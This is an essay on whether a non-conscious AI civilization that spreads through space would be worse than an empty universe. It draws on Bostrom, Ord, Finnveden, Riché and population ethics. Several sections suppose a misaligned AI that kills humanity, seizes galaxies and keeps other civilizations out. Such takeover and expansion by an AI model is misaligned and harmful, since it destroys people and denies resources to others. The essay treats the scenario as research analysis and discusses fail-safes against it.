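# Non-conscious AI expansion and the cosmic resources it would deny to conscious life

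## The comparison and what it assumes

A non-conscious civilization is a technologically capable society that builds, plans and trades, but whose members have no experiences. This matters because machines may one day settle other stars in place of people, and nobody knows whether those machines would feel anything. Suppose such a society replaced humanity, left Earth and spread through the galaxies. Judged only by the experience it contained, it would score zero, the same as an empty universe. But the machines would also use matter, energy and territory that other, conscious beings might have lived on, and the question is whether this makes the outcome worse than an empty universe.

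The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known description of such a society in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As an extreme case, he imagined a world of economic and technical marvels with no one left whose welfare counts, and called it a "Disneyland with no children". Ten years earlier, in *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) had described one way such a world could come about. Evolution left to run freely could keep producing complex and intelligent organization while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about, even if nobody wanted this outcome. He argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which forms of life evolution favours.

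### Zero value as an assumption

The comparison with an empty universe assumes that the machine society has no value of its own, good or bad. This rules out hidden suffering. It also rules out moral theories that would give the machines positive value, either because satisfied preferences count even if nobody feels the satisfaction, or because knowledge or beauty has worth even if nobody experiences it. The assumption isolates the machines' effect on others, since any difference in value between their universe and an empty one must then come from that effect.

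The assumption is disputed for AI systems that people might really build. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill everyone, expect something close to the childless Disneyland afterwards. In a discussion in the book's online supplement, *Losing the Future*, they put the chance that a superintelligence ends up caring about consciousness at "significantly less than" 50 percent, and the chance that it cares about happy experiences lower still. They say this is a guess and that they would give a number only if forced to.

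Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasons in a companion piece, *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the best human player without, as far as anyone can tell, feeling anything. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reasoner, can be written as a one-line equation, and no step in it looks like awareness. Consciousness may do useful work in human brains, but the same problem often has several solutions in nature (mammals chew with teeth, birds grind food in a gizzard), and an AI that began with some of the machinery of consciousness might later replace it with something more efficient. The AIXI example is weaker than the others because an AIXI machine would need infinite computing power. The equation can show that planning does not by definition require experience, but not that a machine anyone could build would do without it. Yudkowsky and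 Soares also concede that current AI systems learn by predicting humans, which could carry over some human machinery.

There are serious reasons to think that AI expansion could include conscious experience or things that humans value. Humans and octopuses are both plausibly conscious, and their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. Consciousness may therefore have evolved separately more than once, which would make it look less like a fluke of the human brain. Several leading theories define consciousness by how a system processes information, and an advanced machine might process information in the same way. An AI with a pointless goal could still feel satisfaction in reaching it, as a person can in buying a luxury watch. AI systems trained on human writing may also absorb human ideas of what is valuable, even where they fail to do what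 their makers intended.

A score of exactly zero is a useful assumption to hold fixed in the comparison, but it is doubtful as a forecast, because it requires that the machines have no experience and never create or keep conscious beings. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that some consciousness might survive, though they expect it to be rare. Even rare consciousness matters at this scale. If conscious beings held one millionth of twenty billion galaxies, they would hold the equivalent of 20,000 galaxies, and the quality of their lives, wonderful or terrible, could outweigh much of what the machines had done to others.

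### Two meanings of "empty"

People who compare the machines with an empty universe may have either of two universes in mind. One is permanently empty, so no conscious life will ever use the resources the machines would take. If the machines spread there, nobody loses anything, and total welfare is zero with or without them.

An open universe has no Earth-originating civilization, but others may still come to use its resources later. They might be aliens from another galaxy or descendants of a species that evolves on Earth long after humans are gone. Preemption happens when the machines take resources before these possible users can. It can make the machines worse than an open universe, but not worse than a permanently empty one, because nobody else would ever have used the resources there.

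Nobody knows which of these universes we live in. An open universe is one that conscious life may settle, but if none ever does, its history is the same as that of a permanently empty universe. Ranking a universe taken over by non-conscious machines below an open one therefore depends on some chance that conscious settlers would have come, and on some view of how good their lives would have been. It also assumes that the machines take resources those settlers could have used. A non-conscious civilization that stayed on Earth, or that visited other galaxies and left them usable, would keep the rest of the universe as open as before.

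### The astronomical-waste argument

The standard case for treating unused resources as a moral loss is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He observes that stars are shining on empty space and that an advanced civilization could have used their energy to support people. To estimate how many people, he starts with the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. With very advanced technology, one star might power 10⁴² computing operations per second. A human brain, on a typical estimate, performs about 10¹⁷ per second or fewer.

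Each star could run 10²⁵ simulated human minds at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has a little over three billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second. Bostrom gives the figure as roughly 10²⁹.

That figure assumes that computers can host conscious experience, which is a large assumption in a debate about non-conscious machines. Bostrom offers a second estimate for readers who doubt it. If an average star could support ten billion biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and every second of delay would prevent more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 10¹⁵, but Bostrom says the exact numbers do not matter as long as they are huge.

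The missing lives amount to a moral loss only under some further premises. Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living, reasoning that a society able to settle a supercluster could probably also arrange minimally good conditions. He also assumes something like the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it, whoever has it. Well-being could consist of pleasure, friendship, good character or the appreciation of beauty, provided that one person's good does not count for less because many others also enjoy theirs, and that a good life in the far future counts as much as one today. Bostrom thinks that both conditions can be relaxed somewhat without changing the result. He reaches a modified conclusion under person-affecting views, which count an outcome as worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway.

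Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed, even though numbers like these seem to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically affect lasts years or decades. Existential risk is the risk that Earth-originating intelligent life dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he reckoned that cutting this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

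According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, many writers now use the phrase for the value lost when expansion fails or goes wrong, whereas Bostrom meant the value lost when expansion is delayed. A non-conscious civilization is an odd case under either usage, because it does expand, perhaps very efficiently, but uses the resources it reaches for something other than conscious life.

### The reachable universe

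Bostrom chose one supercluster because it was big enough to make his point, but a civilization from Earth could in principle go much further. Toby Ord calculated how far in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so light that leaves Earth now makes slower and slower progress across the map of galaxies. Cosmologists use comoving distance, which factors out the expansion and so keeps the galaxies roughly fixed on the map. In those terms, light that set out at the Big Bang can travel 62.9 billion light years in total. It has covered 46.4 billion so far, which is the radius of the observable universe. The remaining 16.5 billion light years are the radius of the region that a signal leaving Earth today could ever reach.

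Ord calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those now observable, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe* had earlier put the number of stars that our radio signals will ever pass at about 2 × 10²¹, near the bottom of Ord's range. Even 10²¹ stars is a hundred million times the number in Bostrom's supercluster. The region shrinks slowly as the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of range, losing about three a year, or one part in five billion.

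Spacecraft travel more slowly than light, so the universe reachable by probes from Earth is smaller than the universe reachable by light. Its radius is proportional to the probes' speed, and its volume to the cube of that speed. At half the speed of light, probes could reach an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach a thousandth, or about 20 million. To get that far, they would have to keep their speed up by thrusting or by stopping to relaunch, because the expansion of space slows anything that coasts. A probe that only coasted could lose as much as half its range. A civilization whose probes travelled below about 0.2 per cent of the speed of light might never leave the Milky Way. Yudkowsky and Soares write that no disaster on Earth can touch more than "a few billion galaxies", which matches Ord's count for probes moving at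 somewhat more than half the speed of light.

It is less clear how much of this anyone could use. Ord notes that dark matter and the thin plasma between galaxies make up 98 per cent of all matter, and people have little idea how to exploit either. Stars, on the other hand, contain far more energy than they give off as light. They radiate away less than 0.1 per cent of their mass, while matter that spirals into a black hole gives off 5.7 per cent of its mass as light. A machine civilization that only collected starlight might therefore leave later arrivals most of a galaxy's energy, if it let them in, while one that fed the stars to black holes would leave them far less.

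Ord worked out these limits for an otherwise lifeless universe. This matters for the comparison because preemption harms nobody in a lifeless universe. If there are rivals, the machines may stop at a border well short of 16.5 billion light years, so 20 billion galaxies is the most they could take. The rivals could also start from beyond the machines' reach. A civilization that sets out now from anywhere within 33 billion light years of Earth could compete for some part of the affectable universe. That region has twice the radius of the affectable universe and eight times its volume.

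All these distances depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is −1 if the density is constant. Ord explains that the reachable region stays finite, with roughly similar results, for any constant w between −1 and −1/3. If w were higher than −1/3, there would be no limit to the reachable region. A civilization could then reach any number of galaxies and would eventually meet others on every side, however rare life is, though most matter might have decayed by then.

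Recent data leave some doubt about whether dark energy is constant. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) analyses results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps galaxies to trace the history of the expansion. Combined with observations of supernovae and the afterglow of the Big Bang, these results give about three-sigma evidence that dark energy changes over time, short of the five sigma that physicists usually require for a discovery. In the fitted model, w climbs to large positive values in the future, but this extrapolates well beyond the data, and the paper itself looks for models without this behaviour. Unevenly spread matter might also mimic a change in dark energy. In *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026) simulated universes with uneven matter and dark energy that is constant on average, then calculated what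 20 observers inside them would infer. One of the 20 arrived at values consistent with the DESI result at two sigma. Ord's figures remain a reasonable working estimate, though the outer boundary might move or vanish.

### From delay to denial

Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by settling space late. On the total view, the loss is the same whether a slow start, an asteroid or a machine civilization that arrived first keeps a star from supporting people. It also doesn't matter whether those people would have been human. If an average star could support ten billion people, Bostrom's cautious figure, and each lived about a century, machines that kept conscious settlers away from it would prevent about a hundred million lives a year.

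The loss also lasts longer than a loss through delay, which ends once the late settlers arrive. A loss through preemption continues for as long as the machines hold the star or until nothing usable remains, and the smallest stars burn for trillions of years. But Bostrom's premise that the lives would be worth living is harder to defend when the settlers are aliens. He wrote about human lives and based the premise partly on the common belief that human lives today are typically worthwhile, and nobody has comparable experience of alien lives.

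The main difficulty is that taking a star deprives conscious life only if some conscious life would otherwise have had it. Bostrom observed in a footnote that the larger the region we consider, the less certain we can be that another civilization will not have colonized significant parts of it before we could get there. By contrast, Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, a blog post on Bostrom's paper, worried that people who have not thought carefully about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens, may overestimate the chance that others already occupy most of the universe.

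Bostrom used the footnote to caution about how much we could claim as ours to lose, but it also affects the comparison with machines. If conscious aliens would have settled a galaxy anyway, an asteroid that kills humanity causes a smaller loss than a count of stars suggests, because the aliens will still live there. A machine civilization that takes the galaxy first keeps those aliens out as well. If nobody else would ever have come, the asteroid causes the full loss, and the machines add nothing to it.

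## The case that it is worse than an empty universe

Several writers have argued that an AI that killed everyone and then spread through space would be worse than a pandemic or nuclear war that killed everyone, because only the AI would keep other civilizations from using the stars.

In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact …*, a user called Evira argued that a rogue AI would have an interest in keeping the resources around Earth, so aliens would be unlikely to get them. A biotechnology or nanotechnology disaster, by contrast, would leave alien settlement fairly probable. Evira also thought that aliens might share some human values, since fun and learning exist because they helped our ancestors survive, and the same could be true elsewhere. If so, people should put more effort into preventing the catastrophes that shut aliens out.

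A discussion on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI risk, reached the same conclusion from two assumptions. The question, *What are the strategic implications if aliens and Earth …*, asked readers to suppose that alien civilizations produce about as much value as Earth's would, judged by what humanity would want on reflection, and that they are common enough to leave very few resources unused. One reply said that a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, then "looks much worse" than nuclear extinction if the AI goes on to settle space. After a nuclear war, aliens would soon claim the resources and do about as much good with them, though some value would be lost because they would start later. The reply recommended building fail-safes into AI so that it does not expand if alignment fails.

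### How the argument developed

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, had already worked out much of the reasoning about displacement in the last section of *Ranking Explanations of the Fermi Paradox*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering that he updated in February 2015 and later extended with material from 2016. Tomasik asks whether aliens will ever exist, whereas most discussions of the Fermi paradox concern whether they exist now. He assumes that the first spacefaring civilization in a region takes permanent control of it and prevents others from developing there. If such civilizations arise often, "our impact comes mainly from displacing someone else who would have arisen". If they arise rarely, our impact comes from whether anyone settles the region at all. A simple calculation gave him more than 99.9 per cent confidence that others would come in our place, but he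 trusted its inputs so little that he would not go above about 70 per cent.

Tomasik also expects a rogue AI to expand. He argues that AI takeovers cannot explain why the sky looks empty, because an AI that destroyed its makers would generally colonize space. But he does not treat the displacement of conscious life as a loss, because he thinks settling space would probably create more suffering than it prevents. For the same reason, he regards human expansion as most clearly bad in regions that no one else would have colonized.

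Other writers connected these facts to the value of human survival. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz (2018) pointed out that the universe might not stay empty after human extinction, since extraterrestrials, an uncontrolled AI or the descendants of other animals might settle it. Lukas Finnveden (2019) expressed displacement as a formula in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* and credited many of the ideas to Tomasik's last section. The first reply to Evira's post cites Finnveden, so that discussion dates from 2019 or later. Another participant, who had often discussed such questions with people who work on existential risk, suspected that very little of this thinking had been published.

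Maxime Riché makes this argument most fully in a series of posts that began with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* in February 2025. The series covers how common aliens are and what their civilizations would be worth. In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, published in March 2025, he explicitly argues that a misaligned AI's expansion could have negative value rather than zero value. He assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would produce a future of negligible value, and concludes that it could still do great harm by taking resources from aliens who might have used them well. He calls work on limiting this harm "Plan B" because it starts from the assumption that alignment has failed.

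### The size of the loss

How much worse the machines are than an open universe depends on five quantities:

**Loss = p × R × s × v × (1 − d)**

| Factor | Meaning | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the AI expands and holds its territory | Empirical |
| R | Resources it takes, here counted in galaxies | Empirical |
| s | Displaced share: the fraction of R that others would have reached in its absence | Empirical |
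| v | Value per galaxy that those others would have produced | Partly moral |
| d | Fraction of that value lost because they arrive later | Empirical |

If v = 1, the others would create as much value with a galaxy as a flourishing human civilization would. Estimating v involves both an empirical question, what aliens would do with a galaxy, and a moral one, how much that would be worth. Riché makes a similar distinction. His "Civ-Saturation Hypothesis" is that others would claim most of the resources whether or not humanity did, and his "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis" is that they would produce about as much value with them as humanity would.

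The formula also relies on something like the total view, as Bostrom's argument did. Someone who cared only about humans and their descendants would set v to zero for aliens, however happy they were, and would see no difference between the machines and an empty universe.

The factors s and d both involve lateness, but they measure different losses. Galaxies that nobody else could reach in time reduce s. The reachable universe shrinks over time, and Finnveden calculates that a civilization starting ten billion years from now could reach only 15 per cent of the volume that Earth can reach today. The factor d covers galaxies that others do reach, but only after some of the stars have burned out or some of the time for using them has passed.

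The loss formula is a special case of the one in Finnveden's post, which values any civilization from Earth, good or bad. In the letters used here, his formula is p × R × (m − s × v), where p is the chance that Earth's civilization lasts long enough to take the territory and m is the value it produces per galaxy. The m term is what the civilization creates, and the s × v term is what others would have created on the same territory. For a non-conscious civilization m is zero, so only the second term remains, as a loss. Multiplying it by (1 − d) accounts for late arrival and gives the loss formula.

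Finnveden's version also shows that the argument does not require m to be exactly zero. Machines with a few pleasant experiences would still be worse than an open universe if they produced less value per galaxy than s × v × (1 − d). A human civilization that used its galaxies badly could also be worse than an open universe for the same reason.

### A hundred galaxies

Evira gave a simplified example in the discussion under the post. Suppose there is one technologically advanced civilization for every hundred galaxies, and each can reach its own hundred and those of its neighbours. A rogue AI from Earth takes our hundred, turns them into something like paperclips and keeps everyone else out. If a biotechnology disaster had killed us instead, a neighbouring civilization could have expanded into our galaxies and done something worthwhile with them.

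Adding illustrative numbers to the example shows how the formula works. Suppose the AI is certain to expand and hold all hundred galaxies (p = 1, R = 100). Without it, others would reach 64 per cent of them (s = 0.64, an average from Finnveden's simulations), create as much value in each galaxy as humans would (v = 1), and lose a tenth of the value by arriving late (d = 0.1).

| Who uses the hundred galaxies | Value |
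|---|---|
| Non-conscious machines | 0 |
| Whoever comes later, in an open universe | 57.6 |
| A human civilization of equal quality | 100 |

In the open universe, others reach 64 galaxies and get nine tenths of the possible value from each, for a total of 57.6. Human extinction without an AI takeover therefore loses 42.4, because latecomers make up for more than half of what humanity would have done. Extinction followed by machine expansion loses the full 100. One reply to Evira, using similar figures but no discount for lateness, concluded that preventing an AI that expands this way is worth about three times as much as preventing extinction.

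The result depends heavily on s. In Evira's version the neighbours can reach all hundred galaxies, so s is 1 and the open universe scores 90. If nobody else would ever have come, s is 0 and the open universe scores 0, the same as the machines. With s at 0.64, to match the open universe the machines would need to produce value of 0.576 per galaxy, more than half of what a flourishing human civilization would achieve.

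### Why territory and displaced share go together

The example sets R and s separately, but in reality both depend on how common expanding civilizations are. If they are common, the machines soon run into neighbours and get little territory, but almost all of it would have gone to someone else. If they are rare, the machines can take an enormous territory, most of which would have stayed empty. A large R therefore tends to come with a small s, so multiplying their separate averages gives the wrong answer.

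Suppose that two universes are equally likely. In the crowded one, the machines take 10 galaxies, all of which others would have reached. In the sparse one, they take 190, of which others would have reached 19. On average, the machines displace others from 14.5 galaxies. Multiplying the average territory, 100 galaxies, by the average displaced share, 55 per cent, gives 55 galaxies. This overstates the loss almost fourfold, because it combines the large territory of the sparse universe with the high displaced share of the crowded one.

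Finnveden's simulations show the same pattern. At his median estimate of how common civilizations are, probes from Earth arrive first in only 0.5 per cent of the space they could reach, and others would eventually have reached nearly all of that. Earth gets much more room in universes with fewer civilizations. Averaged over all the possibilities, Earth gets 5 per cent of its reachable space, and others would have occupied 64 per cent of that territory. Multiplying the two gives the average share of the reachable universe that Earth takes and others would otherwise have occupied, which is 3.2 per cent. The multiplication is valid because the 64 per cent is a share of Earth's total territory across the simulations, so it already gives more weight to the sparse universes, where Earth takes the most.

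Finnveden assumes expansion at 80 per cent of the speed of light, at which Ord's figures imply about ten billion reachable galaxies. The machines would then take about 500 million on average, of which others would have used about 330 million. Applying the 64 per cent to all ten billion would overstate this about twentyfold, because the machines could take them all only if they had no rivals. Finnveden's averages also depend on a disputed way of weighting the possible universes, so 330 million is only a rough guide to the scale.

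The loss caused by one machine civilization should be greatest when other civilizations are neither very common nor very rare. According to Riché's *Other civilizations would claim 84% of our cosmic resources* (2025), Earth's territory starts to shrink once there is about one spacefaring civilization per reachable universe, and from there falls roughly in proportion as they become more common. The displaced share cannot rise above 100 per cent to make up for this. With a handful of civilizations per reachable universe, there are enough others to use the territory, but they are far enough apart for the machines to take much of it first.

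This trade-off is weaker if the others start late. Tomasik draws our reachable region as sixteen squares, each holding a few galaxies. A civilization that sets out now can take all sixteen, but one that appears much later can fill only the square it starts in, because the expansion of space has put the rest out of reach. If each square has an 80 per cent chance of producing a late civilization, such civilizations would have settled about thirteen of the sixteen without us. If the chance is 10 per cent, they would have settled only one or two. In the 80 per cent case, the machines take a large territory and displace others from most of it, because they set out before there was anyone to stop them.

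### How the argument could fail

The loss disappears if any of p, R, s or v is zero, or if d is one. It becomes a gain if v is negative, meaning the others would have done more harm than good. Otherwise the machines are still worse than an open universe, though perhaps only slightly.

A late start is unlikely to remove the loss. Tomasik estimates that it changes the result by at most a factor of about two, since a civilization that starts at a random point in the available time has, on average, half of it left. That would make d about 0.5 and reduce the open universe's score in the example from 57.6 to 32. Riché estimates that delay wastes only 6 per cent of the resources, although he calls this figure speculative. He gives a 50 per cent chance that the most important resources are dark energy, dark matter or free gas, which decay slowly or not at all, and another 20 per cent chance that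 Earth produces a second civilization fairly soon. In the remaining 30 per cent of cases, he estimates that delay wastes about a fifth of the resources. The 50 per cent figure is generous, since dark matter and dark energy may never be usable, but the smallest stars would outlast even a delay of tens of billions of years.

The amount of territory, R, affects how much is at stake but not the order of the three outcomes, unless the machines never expand at all. If they could take only one galaxy instead of a hundred, every score in the example would be a hundred times smaller, and the machines would still come last.

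p already accounts for the chance that they stay at home or fail to keep others out. One person who replied to Evira broadly agreed with the argument but thought that many AI catastrophes would leave room for aliens. The AI might meet a stronger rival, trade with its neighbours, or emerge from a disaster that looks nothing like a single agent seizing control. The respondent would not put more than 90 per cent on any particular feature of a world after an AI catastrophe. Riché assumes a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI creates a spacefaring civilization, partly because destroying humanity may take less ability than surviving without it. At p = 0.5, the expected loss in the example falls to 28.8.

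The value of the others, v, is harder to estimate. Riché guesses that alien civilizations would produce 95 to 99 per cent as much value per unit of resources as one from Earth, and uses 90 per cent in his calculations. His main reason is that we know too little about the far future to predict a difference between them. This supports giving both the same expected value, but it doesn't establish what that value is. His 80 per cent confidence range for the ratio is 0.25 to 2.

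Riché's assumption also weakens the argument, because if aliens resemble us, many of them will lose control of their own AI, and some of the galaxies that our machines take would otherwise have gone to other non-conscious machines. The 90 per cent in Riché's model is a fraction of what Earth's civilization would produce on average, including the cases where its AI is misaligned and produces nothing. In his optimistic scenario, humanity has a 50 per cent chance of aligning its AI. Every aligned AI creates a spacefaring civilization, and half of the misaligned ones do, so two thirds of spacefaring civilizations are aligned and v is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. In his pessimistic scenario, the chance of alignment is 1 per cent. Only about 2 per cent of spacefaring civilizations are then aligned, v falls below 0.02, and the open universe in the example scores about 1 instead of 57.6.

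The argument is therefore strong if humans are unusually bad at aligning AI, but weak if nearly every civilization fails at it. Riché similarly says that Plan B should appeal most to people who think humanity is especially bad at AI safety compared with aliens at the same stage.

Another reply to Evira suggested a reason to leave room for aliens even if their values are unlike ours. It relies on "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the idea that in a big enough universe, our choices are evidence about what similar reasoners elsewhere will choose. If we take care not to deprive others of resources, distant civilizations are more likely to take the same care with beings who share our values. The machines would then do damage even if the aliens near us had a v of zero by our standards. But this version requires a controversial decision theory, on which it makes sense to choose an action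 because of what it indicates about places it can never affect.

Finally, the argument fails if there is nobody to displace. In a 2023 comment quoted by Riché, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested that one could reasonably give a 90 per cent chance to aliens settling the star systems that we would otherwise have settled. Ord replied that he thought we were more likely to be alone in the affectable universe, though he considered the alternative quite plausible. If we are alone, s is zero unless intelligent life arises again on Earth. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that s is zero, and accepted the example's other numbers for the remaining 10 per cent, would give the open universe an expected score of 5.76. The machines would still score zero and so rank lower, but by a tenth of the original margin.

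## The case that nothing is lost unless someone is deprived

The loss formula counts every galaxy that others would have used, whoever they are. But if machines take a galaxy before anyone lives there, most of the people who would have lived in it never exist. Some philosophers hold that a happy life that never begins is no loss, because nobody exists to be deprived of it. On that view, if machines prevent future civilizations but harm no present one, the universe is no worse than if they had left it open to others.

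### Making people happy and making happy people

Jan Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, argued for this view in reply to a complaint that utilitarians must want as many happy children as possible. He held that we have a utilitarian duty only when we can say whose happiness our act would change. If a child is never conceived, there is no such person. Nor does birth make a child happier, because there is no earlier, unborn child to compare with. Narveson therefore took the classical principle that everyone should be as happy as possible to mean that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. A man does not break this rule by having no son to make happy.

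At the end of the paper, Narveson asks whether a universe containing people would be morally better than one containing none. He thinks it would not, at least on utilitarian grounds, though we might prefer it as a matter of taste. John Broome's *Should We Value Population?* (2005) quotes Narveson's 1973 statement of the view: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

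Narveson does not extend this neutrality to misery. He holds that a couple who can foresee that their child would suffer all its life have a duty not to have it, because if they did, a real person would exist whose misery they could have prevented. This asymmetry oddly implies that machines would improve things by preventing a mostly happy alien civilization with a few wretched members, since only the prevented misery would count. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends the asymmetry. Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, thinks no defence of it succeeds, and that we have about as much reason to fill planets across the galaxy with trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

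Someone who accepts the total view can also object that Narveson's argument is about duties, and that one universe could be better than another even if nobody had a duty to bring it about. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, whom Narveson quotes, preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of one million equally happy beings, but admitted that he did not know how to argue with someone who disagreed. Narveson replied that there was nothing moral to argue about. To make progress, we need to compare what the two views imply in other cases.

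### Three groups of civilizations

Preemption affects other civilizations in three ways. Some already exist when the machines arrive, and might lose their homes or their lives. Others exist whether or not the machines expand, but get less territory because the machines already hold the galaxies they would have settled. Others never arise, because the machines take their planets or stars before intelligent life appears.

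Suppose there is one civilization of each kind, and that we can score the well-being of a whole life, with 8 for a very good one. In the open universe, the first civilization has 10 people. The second has 10 founders and, later, 40 settlers in new galaxies. The third has 40 people. Everyone scores 8. If the machines expand, they strip the first civilization's planets, and its people score 3. The second civilization's founders score 7, and its settlers never exist. The third civilization never arises.

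| Civilization | Open universe | With the machines | Loss, total view | Loss, person-affecting view | Universe's average if only this civilization changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists when they arrive | 10 people at 8 | 10 at 3 | 50 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Exists either way, gets less territory | 50 at 8 | 10 at 7 | 330 | 10 | 7.8 |
| Never arises | 40 at 8 | Nobody | 320 | 0 | 8.0 |
| All three | 100 at 8 | 20, averaging 5 | 700 | 60 | 5.0 |

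On a strict person-affecting view, the machines do less than a tenth of the harm they do on the total view. With realistic numbers the fraction would be far smaller, because the settlers of many galaxies would outnumber the founders by much more than four to one. But if the founders belonged to a species whose members live for millions of years, they might have settled the galaxies themselves, and losing that territory would count as a harm to them even on a person-affecting view.

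The average view, on which an outcome is better the higher its average well-being, gives less stable answers, because they depend on how happy the forestalled people would have been. The third civilization makes no difference in the table only because its people would have been as happy as everyone else. If they had scored 10 each, the machines would have lowered the average from 8.8 to 8 by forestalling them. If they had scored 5, still a life worth living, the machines would have raised it from 6.8 to 8. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, it also includes all past humans, so in a universe with no other civilizations yet, forestalling aliens would be bad only if they would have been happier than humans were on average.

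Narveson also rejected judging a population by its average happiness. He imagined a king telling the people of Fervia that their general happiness is about to rise, because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the country. The average does rise, but no Fervian becomes any happier. In the same way, happy aliens could raise the average happiness of the universe without making anyone already in it better off. People who hold the total view have the opposite complaint, that the average ignores how many people there are. By the average view, adding a trillion people with a happiness of 7.9 to a universe that averages 8 would make it slightly worse.

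### The non-identity problem

Derek Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, argued against the principle that an outcome cannot be worse if it would be worse for no one. He imagined that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years by a method that leaves them unable to have children, so human history ends with them. The principle implies that this would be no worse than humanity continuing. Parfit thought this deeply mistaken. He thought things would probably go very much worse without our successors, given what they could achieve over the next million or billion years, "here and elsewhere in our galaxy".

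Parfit's argument begins with a case where the number of people stays the same. Clare can conceive a child now who will have a disease and die at forty, or wait two months and conceive a child who will live to eighty. Most people think she ought to wait. But if she doesn't, the child who dies at forty has no complaint, because that child's life is well worth living and waiting would have produced a different child. Parfit called this the non-identity problem: her choice seems worse even though it is worse for nobody.

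The problem grows with time because small changes in people's lives affect when they conceive, and so which children they have. Parfit gives the example of a cheap energy policy that warms the climate and kills many people centuries later. If a more expensive policy had been chosen, none of those people would have existed, so the cheap one isn't worse for any of them.

Machine expansion would change who exists in the same way. It does not affect a distant civilization's history until the first sign of the machines arrives. After that, the civilization's members meet different partners and have children at different times. Suppose that the machines leave it one galaxy but take the energy from all the galaxies around it, and that millions of years later the same number of people live there as would have without the machines, but for half as long. None of these people would have existed without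 the machines, so the person-affecting principle implies that their shorter lives make the outcome no worse, which is hard to believe. In the table, the person-affecting loss to the second civilization covers only founders who were already alive.

Some philosophers accept part of Parfit's conclusion. According to Parfit, many hold a "Two-Tier View", on which we have moral reasons to avoid bad effects on future people even when they are worse for no one, but weaker reasons than if they were worse for those people. David Boonin thinks that the outcome in these cases is worse, but that the act is not wrong if it is worse for no one. On his view, the machines still rank below the open universe, because we are ranking outcomes, not judging whether an act is wrong.

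But these cases do not settle what to think about a civilization that never arises. Clare will have one child either way, whereas the machines change how many people ever live, and Parfit says such cases raise the hardest questions. Someone could agree that whoever exists should have a good life and still be neutral about whether extra people exist.

One might instead count everyone who will exist and ignore people who are merely possible. *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* raises a difficulty for this view, using the example of a child whose life would be bad. While she is merely possible, her interests do not count, so her parents may have her. Once they decide to have her, she is a future person whose interests do count, so they ought not to. If they change their minds, she is merely possible again. Designers deciding whether to make an AI leave distant galaxies alone would face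 a similar difficulty. If they decided to, the aliens who later arose there would be future people whose interests supported the decision. If they decided not to, those aliens would never exist, so there would be no interests to weigh against the decision.

### Broome's objection to neutrality

Broome says he shares the intuition of neutrality, which he takes to mean that bringing someone into existence is neither good nor bad in itself if that person's well-being falls anywhere between a bad life and a very good one. He then shows that "neutral" cannot mean "equally good". If adding a person were exactly as good as not adding her, two worlds that add her would be equally good even if her life went better in one of them. But that world is plainly better, because she is better off in it and nobody is worse off.

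Neutrality could instead mean that the worlds are incommensurate, so neither is better but they are not equally good either. This avoids the contradiction, but Broome finds that it makes neutrality "greedy", because a supposedly neutral change in population can cancel a real harm.

The same thing happens with machines. Imagine neighbours who exist either way and an equal number of latecomers who may never arise:

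- In the open universe, the neighbours score 8 and the latecomers 4.
- In the machine universe, the neighbours score 7 and the latecomers never exist.
- In a third universe, both score 7.

The third universe is better than the open one, because the latecomers gain three points each while the neighbours lose one. The machine universe differs from the third only in lacking the latecomers. If 7 lies within the neutral range, their absence does not make it worse. The machine universe then cannot be worse than the open one either, because the third is better than the open one. This follows even though the machines have hurt the neighbours and helped nobody.

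This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to count only the harm to existing civilizations, because they could not say that even this harm made the machine universe worse. Broome makes the same point about global warming, which will kill huge numbers of people but will also change how many people ever live. The more two populations differ, the more harm greedy neutrality can cancel out. Machine expansion could change the population more than any other event, so greedy neutrality could cancel out the most harm in that case.

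Broome concludes that there can be at most one neutral level of well-being, not a range. Adding people above it is good and adding people below it is bad. On the simplest total view, the level is zero, where a life is just worth living. On the average view, it is everyone else's average well-being. Critical-level utilitarianism sets a fixed level that may be higher than zero. Broome had already examined whether the average and critical-level theories could accommodate neutrality in *The Welfare Economics of Population* (1996).

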